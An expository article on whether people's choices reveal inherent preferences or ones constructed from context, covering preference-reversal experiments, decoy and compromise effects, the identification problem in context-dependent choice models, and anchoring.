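# Inherent and constructed preferences: why stability over time does not tell them apart

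## What are inherent and constructed preferences?

Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers disagree about what a person's choices express. One tradition holds that a choice expresses a taste, need or leaning that the person had before anyone offered the options. Another holds that people often have no ready answer and form a preference while they choose, based on the options, the wording of the question and the setting. Researchers call the first kind of preference inherent and the second constructed. The distinction matters most for predicting choices in circumstances that nobody has yet observed, because an inherent preference should still hold there and a constructed one may not.

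Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2008 exchange in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*. Itamar Simonson, a Stanford marketing scholar whose own experiments had helped to establish the constructive view, argued that his field had taken it too far. He gave the example of sleeping contentedly without a pillow for 55 years, then trying one and liking it. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008), a commentary on Simonson's article, saw no easy way to tell whether he had been disposed to like pillows all along or whether the shop and the trial had created the liking. A dormant liking may have become active, or something in the shop may have produced the attraction without his noticing, even though he was an expert on such influences.

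A *revealed preference* is what a person is observed to choose, whatever caused the choice. The *context* of a choice is the option set, the wording, the method of asking and the setting. An *inherent preference* is a disposition in the person that the context of the present choice does not produce. The person may not know of it, and it may change slowly. A *constructed preference* is one that the person forms at the moment of choice from the task and its context. Simonson's revealed preference was for no pillow for 55 years and for a pillow after that, and the dispute is only about what caused those choices.

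### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The constructive view grew out of experiments in which researchers asked people for the same preference in two ways and got different answers. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out because they assume *procedure invariance*, the principle that a person's ranking of the options does not depend on the method of asking.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested the principle on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analysed 53 complete games by 44 volunteers, who played for their own money against a professional dealer. In the first half of a game the player saw bets in pairs and chose which to play. One bet in each pair, the "P bet", offered a high probability of a modest win. The other, the "$ bet", offered a small probability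 of a large one. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a later review of this research, gives a typical pair:

- P bet: 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, 1 chance in 12 to lose 24 chips.
- $ bet: 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips, 10 chances in 12 to lose 5 chips.

The two bets are worth the same on average. The P bet yields (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips per play, and the $ bet yields (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips.

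In the second half, the player saw each bet alone, "owned" it, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it back. A spin of the roulette wheel then set the dealer's counter-offer. If the counter-offer was at least the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the counter-offer; otherwise the player had to play it. The player's price therefore determined whether the bet was sold, but not how much the dealer paid, so players could only lose by naming a price other than what the bet was worth to them.

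Players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often. Yet the $ bet received the higher selling price about 88% of the time, and 87% of the players who had chosen the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet. Over all the favourable pairs in the casino, players chose the P bet 229 times and then priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher, happened in 25 of 255 cases, or 10%.

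That asymmetry matters because careless players would contradict themselves in both directions, and these players mostly did so in one. Lichtenstein and Slovic never asked a player the same question twice, so they could not measure how often people contradict themselves by chance, but they argued that no reasonable rate of error would produce such figures. They also included unfavourable bets, made by exchanging the wins and losses in the favourable ones. With these bets the reversal ran the other way, and players who chose the $ bet priced the P bet higher in 76% of cases. If players had merely liked to ask high prices, or wanted more chances to gamble, the unfavourable bets would not have shown this opposite reversal.

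Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone who prices an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. Starting from 79 chips therefore leads to a higher price than starting from 12. On their account, someone who chooses between two bets does not need a figure in chips and gives more weight to the probabilities. Later experiments, which Slovic reviews, fit this account. When the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, which translate less directly into a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also appears without gambling. When participants were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

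In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen artefacts that might explain preference reversals, including that psychologists had run the sessions. They designed experiments to remove these artefacts, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The market may have taught people to express preferences they already had, or it may have been another context in which people constructed consistent answers because inconsistent ones were penalised.

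The stakes were smaller than the review suggests. Slovic values the chips at 25 cents, but according to the original report, players chose 5-cent chips in 32 of the 53 games and 25-cent chips in only three. The casino study is therefore weaker evidence about high-stakes decisions, though a Swiss-led team that raised the payoffs in 1982 still found a substantial share of preference reversals.

When people's choices and prices imply opposite preferences, neither is obviously the real one. Slovic borrows an image from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compared theories of value to three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best. Twenty-three years earlier, the casino report had interpreted the same reversals more cautiously.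 It concluded that a gambler's simplifying strategies may "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which presupposes that he has such a system and that the method of asking distorts it.

### Adding an option to the set

In the casino, people answered different questions about the same options. Two other findings come from changing the options while keeping the question the same. The examples below use invented numbers for wireless headphones.

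| Option | Price | Battery life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | 20 hours |
| B | $160 | 32 hours |
| C | $220 | 44 hours |
| D | $180 | 30 hours |

The shopper faces a real trade-off between A and B, because B costs $60 more but offers 12 more hours. Suppose that 50 shoppers in 100 choose A and 50 choose B. The shop then adds D, which is worse than B on both price and hours but worse than A only on price. Hardly anyone buys D, but its presence makes B look good, and the split might become 40 for A, 58 for B and 2 for D. This is the *attraction effect*, also called asymmetric dominance, and D is the decoy. If every shopper had a fixed ranking of the headphones, an extra option could take buyers away from B but could never bring it new ones. The rise in B's share therefore violates what choice theorists call regularity, a property of any collection of fixed rankings.

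In the *compromise effect*, the shop adds C instead. C is a sensible product, and adding it makes B the middle option rather than the expensive one. The split might now be 25 for A, 45 for B and 30 for C. Among the shoppers who still choose A or B, the share choosing B has risen from 50% to 64%.

Fixed rankings could produce that second set of figures, because B's total share fell. But 25 of the shoppers who left A for C would have to rank the longest battery first, the lowest price second and the middle option last, which is an odd pattern for so many people. Tracking individual shoppers would be a cleaner test, because no single ranking can explain why someone takes A from the pair and B from the set of three.

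These effects are usually evidence for construction, but they also depend on preferences that existed beforehand. Kivetz and colleagues point out that a decoy can sway only a person who already wants more of the good attributes and less of the bad ones. D makes B look better because the shopper prefers lower prices and longer battery life, and the headphone display did not create those preferences. The shopper seems to have no settled exchange rate between dollars and hours of battery life, so the context supplies one. On this reading, the direction of a preference is inherent and the trade-off is constructed. A model can combine the two, as Tversky and Simonson did in 1993 by adding a context-dependent term to a context-free value.

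### Simonson's objection and the replies

In *Constructive consumer choice processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) take the strong form of the constructive position, calling consumer choice "inherently constructive". They argue that people have limited capacity to process information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy suits the task. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe this approach and the economists' assumption that preferences already exist as two poles, with most researchers somewhere in between.

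Simonson accepted that construction often matters but objected to the conclusions researchers drew from the demonstrations. People find it difficult to judge an attribute in absolute terms or to weigh one attribute against another, so they rely on whatever relative comparison is available. This difficulty may largely explain a long list of separate effects. He also thought that some key demonstrations used rather unusual tasks and may have benefited from the effects they were meant to demonstrate, because an experimenter who knows that context sways choices can pick the options and wording that sway them most. Kivetz and colleagues mostly agree, and add that few studies check whether an effect lasts beyond the session and that most measure what people prefer when choosing a product but not when using it.

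The charge of artificiality applies less to the casino study, whose players gambled their own money outside the laboratory in games lasting one to four hours. But Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets in each pair on expected value, so a player who cared mainly about average winnings would have been close to indifferent, and a small influence would have been enough to change their choice. Reversals still occurred when other researchers gave the two bets different expected values. The effect therefore looks real, but the study does not show how many everyday choices are as finely balanced as these.

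Simonson argued that people have inherent preferences, which he defined as "stable preference components or dispositions" that a person has over an extended period, even before they are tested. In his reply to the commentators, *Regarding inherent preferences*, he applied this to someone who has never tasted liquorice or chilli peppers, or never tried the Nintendo Wii, a game console with a motion-sensitive controller. He assumed that how much the person will like or dislike the thing is largely determined in advance, although context may mask it. He expected such dispositions to show most clearly when people experience an object and have few reference points.

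Kivetz and colleagues use general dispositions to explain how someone could have an inherent preference about a product they have never encountered, or that no company has made yet. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed toward sweet foods, and that disposition becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli once the child has tried both. Similarly, a buyer may have long wanted lifelike games without having any view about motion-sensitive controllers. Kivetz and colleagues favor the term "disposition" because "preference" suggests an active comparison between objects. They allow that dispositions can be conscious or unconscious, but their ally Simonson denied that dormant inherent preferences are either, or that they are attitudes stored in memory. His idea seems closer to the solubility of sugar, which is a property sugar has even when it is dry.

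Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to him in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that the literature already acknowledged and studied stable preferences, and that such preferences are compatible with theories of construction. (Their 1998 article had granted that people have firm preferences for some objects.) They also found the notion of an "inherent" preference unclear, and recommended the existing research on the conditions under which preferences become stable. They added that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, a good night's sleep on a new pillow is not clear evidence of a prior disposition, because the price, the brand or the salesman's talk may have improved the night.

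The charge of unclarity has some merit. If Simonson had disliked the pillow, a defender of inherent preferences could have replied that context had masked his liking, or that the liking had faded while dormant. A constructionist could likewise attribute almost any choice, even a steady one, to some unmeasured feature of the setting. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently hard to test which kind of preference drove a given choice, and they ask for patience with a young idea. That is reasonable for a research programme, but it means that the pillow example illustrates the problem without being evidence for either side.

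### Two ambiguous words

Some of the disagreement is about what "constructed" means. In *Values and preferences* (2011), Warren, McGraw and Van Boven distinguish two senses of the word. In the first sense, a preference is constructed if it *changes across contexts*. They contend that all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of judgement and choice. For example, people's goals shape what they prefer, and goals depend heavily on the situation. In the second sense, a preference is constructed if the person *calculates* it during the choice instead of retrieving it ready-made. How far this happens depends on goals, cognitive constraints and experience.

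Calculation and sensitivity to context do not always occur together. A strict vegan who reads the label on every unfamiliar packet works out an answer each time and comes to the same one in a supermarket, at a party or on a train, so the preference is calculated but hardly sensitive to context. Someone who always drinks coffee at the office and tea at home, without thinking about it, has a preference that involves almost no calculation but changes with the setting. A constructed preference in the full sense, formed at the moment of choice from the task and its context, has both properties. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For instance, the time someone takes over a decision may indicate how much they calculate, but not whether they would decide differently elsewhere.

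"Inherent" is also ambiguous, and its ambiguity causes more trouble for the question of stability. It can mean that a preference is *independent of the present context*, so that it persists when the options, the wording or the setting change. It can also mean that *no context has ever shaped* the preference, which is a far stronger claim. A love of spicy food acquired over a childhood of spicy meals would fit the first description but not the second.

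Simonson claimed only the first. He expected inherent preferences to evolve, even while dormant, with changes in the components of an overall disposition. Kivetz and colleagues list genetics, early childhood experience, needs, goals and values as sources of dispositions, and the environment can shape most of these. Showing that upbringing or habit formed a taste therefore does not refute Simonson. Nor does a taste's survival through a change of setting show that the person was born with it, or that it would have been the same after a different past.

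### Three accounts of a steady choice

Once we separate these meanings, a choice that stays the same for years no longer has an obvious explanation. Before Simonson started using the pillow, a complete log of his nights would have shown the same choice about twenty thousand times in a row. An observer might have concluded from it that he had a deep and settled preference for sleeping without one. But at least three different histories could have produced that log.

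He might have had a *fixed preference*, a disposition that neither present nor past contexts altered over the period in question. That would explain why he kept using the log. But if he had a fixed dislike of pillows, he should not have taken to one so readily, unless the shop or the trial constructed the liking. If he instead had a fixed liking for pillows, 55 years of consistent behaviour suggested the opposite preference, because he never put the liking to the test.

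Or he had a *repeatedly constructed preference*, one he built anew each time in the same context. Every night he faced the same bed with no pillow on it, and this led to the same result. Kivetz and colleagues warn that what looks like a stable preference may be the product of an unchanging choice context. We can then explain the log without assuming anything lasting in the person, beyond whatever makes people respond to that context in that way.

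The remaining possibility is a *preference formed by past context*, which earlier settings produced but which now survives a change of setting. Years of sleeping flat may have made him comfortable that way, so that he would have ignored the pillow in a hotel too. Kivetz and colleagues also allow for this, suggesting that a local effect of context may alter how the more stable preferences develop. Researchers have not settled whether such effects persist. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, which tests whether the attraction effect carries over to later choices, describes earlier findings as mixed, although some researchers report constructed preferences that lasted for years.

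The three histories differ in how the man would have slept under other circumstances. If someone put a pillow on the bed, a repeatedly constructed preference should change at once, while a fixed preference and one formed by past context should both persist. To tell those two apart, an observer would have to know how the same man would have slept after a different past. More than one history can also be true of the same person, since a disposition and a setting can each contribute to a single choice. The log of his nights, however long, does not show how he would have slept with a pillow or after a different past.

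## Why can the same choices fit both accounts?

When two explanations predict exactly the same choices, no amount of data in the log favours either one. This differs from an ordinary shortage of data, such as having seen only ten tosses of a coin, where more tosses would give a better estimate of its bias. Econometricians call the problem a failure of *identification*. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, say that a dataset identifies a model if no two settings of the model's unknown numbers give the same probabilities for the choices in the data. That definition also applies here. Extra assumptions can restore identification, but the conclusion then depends on which assumptions a researcher makes, so it matters whether anyone can check them.

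### A formula with two parts

Kivetz and colleagues work from a model that Tversky and Simonson (1993) proposed in *Context-Dependent Preferences*. They write it as

V(x,S) = v(x) + θg(x,S)

Here x is an option, S is the set on offer, and V is the value that guides the choice. The term v(x) stays the same whatever else is in the set. The term g(x,S) is what the option gains or loses because of the other options in the set, and θ is the weight on that gain or loss. Kivetz and colleagues treat v as the inherent part of the preference and θg as the constructed part. Wording and setting could also enter through g, as the option set does.

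In Tversky and Simonson's version, g comes from comparing the options in pairs. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, a later paper that tests the model on decoy experiments, explains that each option has advantages and disadvantages relative to the others, and the disadvantages count more. In the headphone example, B has only advantages over the decoy, while A has one advantage and one disadvantage, so adding the decoy helps B more than A.

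We also need a rule that turns values into choices. Under the common *logit* rule, a person choosing between A and B picks A with probability

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^−D), where D = V(A,S) − V(B,S)

The person picks A 50% of the time if D is 0, 73% if D is 1, and 88% if D is 2. When there are more than two options, D still determines the ratio of A choices to B choices.

### When the option set never changes

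Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time, year after year, from the same two options in the same shop. The record shows that D is 1. According to the formula, D has two parts:

D = [v(A) − v(B)] + θ[g(A,S) − g(B,S)]

The parts could be 1 and 0, making the preference entirely inherent, or 0 and 1, making it entirely constructed. They could also be 3 and −2, in which case the person has a strong liking for A and the shop's influence partly offsets it. Another decade of purchases would give a more precise estimate of the sum but no information about the split. This is the formal version of Kivetz and colleagues' warning that people may repeatedly construct what looks like a stable preference.

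Varying the options a little may not be enough to tell the two accounts apart. Seshadri and colleagues study a model in which every option in a set can raise or lower the appeal of every other. They prove that choices from sets of a single size never identify this model, even if an analyst observes choices from every possible set of three headphones. In their example, people choosing from three options pick option a 80% of the time and options b and c 10% each. If other options never affect the relative appeal of a and b, people choosing between just those two should pick a eight times out of nine. Without that assumption, the choices from the three options are compatible with any result for the pair.

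The analyst may not even know what S was. A sales record shows what someone bought, but seldom which alternatives they noticed. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the most common solution is to assume that everyone considered all the feasible options, or some known part of them. Other researchers look for something that affects either which options people consider or how much they like them, but not both. A 2008 study of computer purchases, for instance, assumed that advertising changes which computers buyers know about but not how much they like them. That assumption makes the estimates possible, but it also rules out one of the main ways advertising might construct a preference.

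### Moving value between the two parts

Now let the set vary as much as anyone likes, and let the analyst see all of it. The split is still not unique. Take any function h(x) that assigns a number to each option, add it to v and subtract it from θg:

V(x,S) = [v(x) + h(x)] + [θg(x,S) − h(x)]

Each option's sum stays the same in every set, so the predicted choices also stay the same. But v has changed, and because h can be any function, v can become any function.

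The invented headphone figures can be read as one shopper's probabilities: 50% each for A and B when they are alone, and 40% for A, 58% for B and 2% for the decoy when all three are on the shelf. The difference in value between B and A is then 0 in the pair and ln(58/40), or about 0.37, in the trio. One analyst starts from the pair and reports that the shopper has no inherent preference between A and B, and that adding the decoy gives B a lead of 0.37. Another starts from the trio and reports that the shopper inherently prefers B by 0.37, and that removing the decoy removes the lead. The analysts agree about every choice the shopper would make, but they can establish only that the lead changes by 0.37 between the two displays. The level of v is meaningful only after someone picks a reference context in which g is set to zero.

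Even without the decoy, A and B are context for each other, so the pair is not a context-free reference. The shopper might have thought A's 20 hours was plenty until seeing B's 32. Offering a single option does not help, because the shopper would take it every time, which reveals nothing about its value relative to others.

Researchers use different conventions. Seshadri and colleagues require each option's effects on the others to sum to zero. In *DeepHalo*, a neural-network model of choice, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an option's context-free value as its value when it stands alone. They acknowledge that choice probabilities do not identify the separate context terms without extra constraints, and that only relative effects can be recovered.

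Even so, the convention is easy to forget when reading the results. Zhang and colleagues test their model on invented market shares for four soft drinks. Pepsi takes 98% against Coke, but each takes 50% against 7-Up. From the model's estimates, they conclude that Pepsi is inherently preferred to Coke, regardless of context. But the estimate they rely on comes from the head-to-head contest, and under their formula it includes any effect each drink has on the other's appeal. Someone who measured both drinks against 7-Up would conclude that they were equally good.

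The soft drinks contain another ambiguity, because the shares describe a crowd. Imagine that half the consumers rank both colas above 7-Up and Sprite, and the other half do the reverse. In each half, 98% rank Pepsi above Coke and 90% rank 7-Up above Sprite. These people never change their rankings, whatever is on the shelf, and yet they reproduce the invented shares exactly in all eleven possible sets. The "context effect" on Coke is then just a fact about who likes what. (The attraction effect is harder to explain away like this, because it violates regularity.)

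Seshadri and colleagues analysed 5,029 real commuting choices and 3,157 choices of transport for shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. They strongly rejected the hypothesis that the relative appeal of two kinds of transport is independent of the other options. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) returns to the same data and finds that the context effects are no longer significant after controls for differences between the travellers. The available options depended heavily on who was travelling. For example, a person without a car would not have driving as an option, and might like buses more or less than a car owner for reasons unrelated to the number of options. The same paper still finds significant context effects in Expedia hotel bookings after such controls, so the results do not show that these effects are always spurious.

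The size of θ, the weight on construction, is also undetermined until someone fixes the scale of g, because doubling θ and halving g leaves their product unchanged. A theory that states exactly how g depends on the options can fix this scale and also rule out the transfer of h(x). Researchers use such theories to get estimates from experiments that deliberately vary the set of options, so the estimates are only as good as the theory of g. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved a related theorem about dividing behaviour into goals and imperfect ways of pursuing them.

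Even if the theory is right, it does not follow that everything in g is constructed. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, in *Extending Compromise Effect Models* (2004), describe a rival explanation of the compromise effect in which buyers are unsure how much battery life they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. A buyer who knows she is average may take the range on the shelf as evidence about what average buyers want, and pick the middle. Her choice changes with the set because she learns from it, and her underlying taste may have existed before she saw the set.

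Kivetz and colleagues conceded that the inherent account is hard to test and falsify, and they blamed cues and dispositions that nobody had measured. Better measurement would help with those, but the freedom to move h(x) is a matter of definition and would remain even if the researcher had measured everything.

### When past contexts feed into the disposition

The formula also does not show where v came from. Kivetz and colleagues describe v as the ordinary value that an economist would have someone maximise. In Tversky and Simonson's original model, though, the first component reflects the *background context* and the second reflects the *local context*, so both depend on context. Simonson and Tversky had drawn this distinction a year earlier in *Choice in Context* (1992). Local effects come from the options now on offer, and background effects come from options that the person met in the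 past.

Experiments demonstrated background effects by giving people different histories and then the same choice. Participants first made three choices between personal computers. For one group, extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte, and for the other it cost 50 cents. Both groups then made the same two choices, with memory at $2. Of those who had seen expensive memory, 52% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen cheap memory. A second version used gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs, and one participant, drawn at random, received the gift they had chosen. When a coupon had cost $5 in cash in the earlier choices, 73% later chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% when it had cost $15. In further experiments, a single earlier comparison had an effect of about the same size.

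An analyst who saw only the final choices would see two groups choose differently from identical sets, and might well attribute the difference to taste. The computer choices have a sensible explanation, since people could have learned what memory normally costs and recognised a bargain. As Simonson and Tversky point out, this explanation works less well for the gifts, because someone who would accept no less than $10 for a coupon has no obvious reason to reconsider after seeing one traded for $5. The experiments show that past options can affect a choice from an unchanged set, but not that the effect lasts, because the questionnaire took at most 25 minutes.

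Background effects also appear in traits that economists usually attribute to the person, such as risk aversion. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, argue that people judge an amount of money partly by how it ranks among amounts they have recently seen. For example, £200 ranks above five of the seven amounts in the set £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, but above only two of the six in the set £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500. In one of their experiments, participants who saw amounts bunched at the low end appeared more risk-averse, by the standard measure, than participants who saw evenly spaced amounts. In another, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a likely 50p and an unlikely £1.50, and they gambled on the larger prize more often when more prices on their receipt lay between the two.

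If earlier contexts can shape v, an experimenter could try every possible set today and see the same underlying ranking each time, even if past contexts had formed that preference. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to compare people who differ only in their pasts, or watch people long enough to see the effect of the past wear off.

### Three people who choose alike

Ruth, Omar and Lena each choose between A and B once per period, in a setting that has been the same for years. Each has D = 1 and so picks A 73% of the time.

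Ruth has a fixed preference, and her D of 1 would be the same anywhere. Omar has no lasting preference between A and B. He gets all of his D from the present context and builds it again each time. Lena has a disposition, d, that slowly absorbs the contexts she meets:

d(t+1) = 0.8d(t) + 0.2c(t)

Each period she keeps 80% of her previous disposition, d, and takes the other 20% from the current push of the context, c. With d and c both at 1, her next disposition is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so it doesn't change. It would also stay at 1 if the weights were 0.5 and 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01, or any other pair that adds up to one. Her years of steady choices therefore don't show how quickly she absorbs a context.

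Now remove the context, so that c falls to 0. The logit rule gives these chances of choosing A:

| Person | Before | One period after | Five periods after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Omar | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Lena, carry-over 0.8 | 73% | 69% | 58% |
| Lena, carry-over 0.99 | 73% | 73% | 72% |

A researcher can identify Omar at once. Lena is harder to place, and how much harder depends on her carry-over. At 0.8, her disposition after five periods is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is a clear decline. At 0.99, it is still about 0.95. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a researcher would need more than 30,000 independent choices before the change and as many again at the five-period mark to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In a short study, the researcher would conclude that her preference was fixed. With a carry-over of 0.99, she would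 take about 111 periods to fall to the 58% that she reaches in five periods with a carry-over of 0.8.

The timing of the follow-up also matters. Someone whose D was half fixed and half due to the present context would drop to 62% immediately and stay there. Lena, with a carry-over of 0.8, reaches 63% in the third period and keeps falling. A researcher who followed up only in that period would struggle to tell whether half of the preference was lasting or all of it was fading, although a few more visits would separate the two cases.

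Even Omar's case is less clear than it looks in the table. In the example, we assumed that c fell to 0. In life, people who leave one setting enter another, and an observer sees only that D dropped from 1 to 0. Perhaps the old shop pushed Omar towards A and the new one is neutral. Or perhaps he has always liked A, the old shop was neutral, and the new one pushes him towards B just enough to cancel that preference. Both explanations fit because we are again free to move h(x). Moving people still shows that their choices depend on the setting, but one move does not reveal which setting shows their real preference. Trying many different new settings would make the second explanation less plausible, since each would have to push against A by the same amount.

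### Slow change is no easier to interpret

So far we have assumed that the preference is constant. Simonson did not require that, and Kivetz and colleagues expect inherent preferences to change slowly. In their account, a context-independent preference drifts as people learn, gain experience, tire of things or shift their loyalties, while the choice context causes fast, local deviations from it. They compare this to the weather, in which seasons and long-term trends set the general course while local currents determine what happens on a given day. They suggest a model in which each customer is in one of several unobserved preference states and rarely moves between them, but the context can make any single choice depart from the current state.

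The speed of a change does not show whether a preference is inherent or constructed, because contexts can also change slowly, and a sudden change of context can have slow effects. Suppose a shopper's chance of choosing A rises from 73% to 77%, 80%, 82%, 83% and 84% over five periods. Ruth could produce this record if her taste for A matured by itself. Omar could produce it if the shop gave A a slightly better display each period, because he would build a slightly stronger preference every time. Lena could produce it if the push from the context jumped once, from 1 to 2, and stayed there. With a carry-over of 0.8, her disposition would climb through 1.2, 1.36, 1.49, 1.59 and 1.67, which gives those percentages.

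Someone who had also recorded the displays could rule out some of these histories. Gradual improvement would count against Lena's version, and a single jump would count against Omar's. If the displays had not changed, Ruth's version would seem most likely, provided that nothing else about the setting had changed either. The choices alone cannot distinguish between these histories, and neither can a model that fits the choices well. Kivetz and colleagues say that a better fit to the data is no reason to think that the models they and others have built represent how people form their preferences.

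## How can context make choices look stable?

Omar, the imaginary shopper with no lasting preference between A and B, chooses steadily because the shop never changes and so influences him the same way each time. But even a familiar real shop contains many cues, and someone who forms a preference on the spot might notice different ones on different days and choose erratically. Context can make choices look stable only if something keeps its influence regular. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found several things that could do this. Some of these have a lasting effect on the person, who then resembles Omar less than Lena, whose disposition is shaped by the contexts she meets.

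### Learning a rule instead of a preference

A shopper who repeatedly weighs price against battery life could learn what an extra hour is worth to her, or she could just learn a quick way to decide. Amir and Levav (2008) distinguish these two kinds of learning in *Choice construction versus preference construction*. Their participants chose repeatedly from sets containing a decoy. They learned a rule tied to that kind of set, and their choices stopped being consistent when the set changed.

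Suppose the headphone shop brings in new models every month but always includes a decoy like D, which only the longer-lasting model clearly beats. A shopper can follow the rule "take the one that clearly beats another" and never decide how many dollars an hour of battery life is worth. Her purchases will look just like those of someone who has always wanted long battery life. Once the shop stops stocking decoys, her rule no longer picks a model, and she faces a trade-off between price and battery life that she never settled.

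She keeps the same rule from one month to the next, but she has no lasting view about price and battery life, even though an observer would infer one from her purchases.

Simonson, Sela and Sood (2017), in *Preference-Construction Habits*, propose that the ways people construct choices can themselves be habits. They present evidence that some consumers habitually avoid extremes, the tendency behind the compromise effect, and that this habit is partly heritable, forms in childhood and varies with age and personality. A shopper with this habit always buys the same headphones from a shop whose range never changes, but buys different ones from a shop with a different range. Her aversion to extremes is then an inherent preference, while her preference for the headphones she buys is constructed from the shop's range.

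Shen and Liu, in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Amir and Levav. They argue that a decoy can teach people how to make a trade-off. The decoy D costs $80 more than A for 10 more hours, or $8 an hour, while B costs $60 more than A for 12 more hours, or $5 an hour. A shopper who sees all three may conclude that $5 an hour is a good rate, and she can still use that rate to judge options after D is removed.

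Their first experiment had 118 business students. One group of 51 chose from pairs in six product categories, including maple syrup, toothpaste and laptops. Another 49 chose from the same pairs with a decoy added, and a control group of 18 made no choices at this stage. After about five minutes on an unrelated questionnaire, everyone chose from the original pairs with a middle option added. The students who had seen decoys chose the middle option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had seen only pairs and 49% for the control group. People who are unsure of their trade-offs should be drawn to the middle, so the decoy group should have chosen it often if the decoys had taught them only a rule.

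Shen and Liu put more weight on a narrower comparison. Students who had chosen the option that the decoy favoured later took the middle option 28% of the time, compared with 40% for students who had chosen the equivalent option from a pair. This comparison is weaker than the one between 31% and 47%, which used groups formed at random. The decoy influenced who chose the favoured option, so the two groups in the narrower comparison may have differed in taste from the start. Even for the random groups, the statistical test seems to treat each student's six choices as independent observations, which overstates the certainty.

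The students could also have remembered the particular product they had chosen, since the same two options came back five minutes later. Shen and Liu cite Yoon and Simonson's *Choice Set Configuration as a Determinant of Preference Attribution and Strength* (2008) for this explanation. In this explanation, people remember an option better when it was clearly better than a decoy, so they keep choosing it and resist the middle option. If so, the students kept an attachment to one product, which would not help them choose among products they had never seen.

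To rule this out, Shen and Liu ran a second experiment with 181 students. Each student made six choices between laptops that differed in processor speed and memory, from sets adapted from Amir and Levav. One group's sets included decoys and the other's did not. After another five-minute break, the students chose from a set with a middle option. This time the two groups took the middle option about equally often, 44% with decoys and 45% without. A difference appeared only when Shen and Liu compared students who had chosen the target laptop (the one the decoys favoured) the same number of times in the first session. Among such students, the odds of taking the middle option were 2.35 times as high for those who had seen no decoys.

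That adjustment creates a problem because the decoys raised the average number of target choices from 1.8 out of six to 3.5. A student who chose the target four times without a decoy probably liked that kind of laptop, while one who chose it four times with decoys may have had no particular liking for it. Matching students on their earlier choices therefore compares different kinds of people.

The simpler comparison in the same data is more informative. In the final set, 18% of the students who had seen decoys chose the laptop of the type the decoys had favoured, against 6% of the others. Some effect of the decoys therefore lasted at least five minutes. It was probably not the extra weight on processor speed that Shen and Liu had in mind. The favoured laptop had more memory than its rival but was slower, so a student who had learned to care more about speed should have moved to the rival.

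The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Someone can avoid the middle option and still be inconsistent about how much speed she would give up for memory. People may also learn different lessons from the same display, and Shen and Liu acknowledge that some of their students could have been following a rule. The decoy effect is too unreliable to assume that people learn either lesson in ordinary shops. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* cites several failures to replicate it, and argues that context affects people's stated prices less than their choices.

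### An arbitrary starting value

A single accident at the beginning is enough to produce the second kind of regularity. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price and say whether they would buy various goods for that amount. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Students with higher numbers offered more, although the digits carry no information about the goods. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. A number that pulls a later estimate towards it is called an *anchor*.

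That effect is arbitrary, but the same students were coherent in offering more for the better goods. Ariely and colleagues found the same combination with an unpleasant noise, which has no familiar market price. After hearing a sample, one group said whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and another group said whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they would require to hear the noise for different lengths of time. The group with the higher anchor demanded more, but both groups wanted more money for a longer noise. In another version, participants bid against each other, and the three lowest bidders had to listen in return for a payment equal to the fourth-lowest bid. The anchor still had a substantial effect.

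Suppose the number each of two shoppers happens to see first leads one to value a basic pair of headphones at $20 and the other to value it at $50. Each would pay 50% more for longer battery life, so they value the better pair at $30 and $75. If both pairs are priced at $40, the first shopper will buy neither and the second would be willing to buy either. Both become more willing to buy if prices fall, and they will behave the same way next year if they keep these values. An economist watching them would see orderly demand and two customers with stable but different tastes. Yet if each had seen the other's starting number, their valuations would have been swapped.

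This is why Ariely and colleagues say that the pattern creates an "illusion of order". They also report that the effect does not decrease as people gain experience with a good, and that market forces do not necessarily reduce it. They conclude that demand curves estimated from market data need not reveal consumers' true preferences in any sense that matters for judging their welfare.

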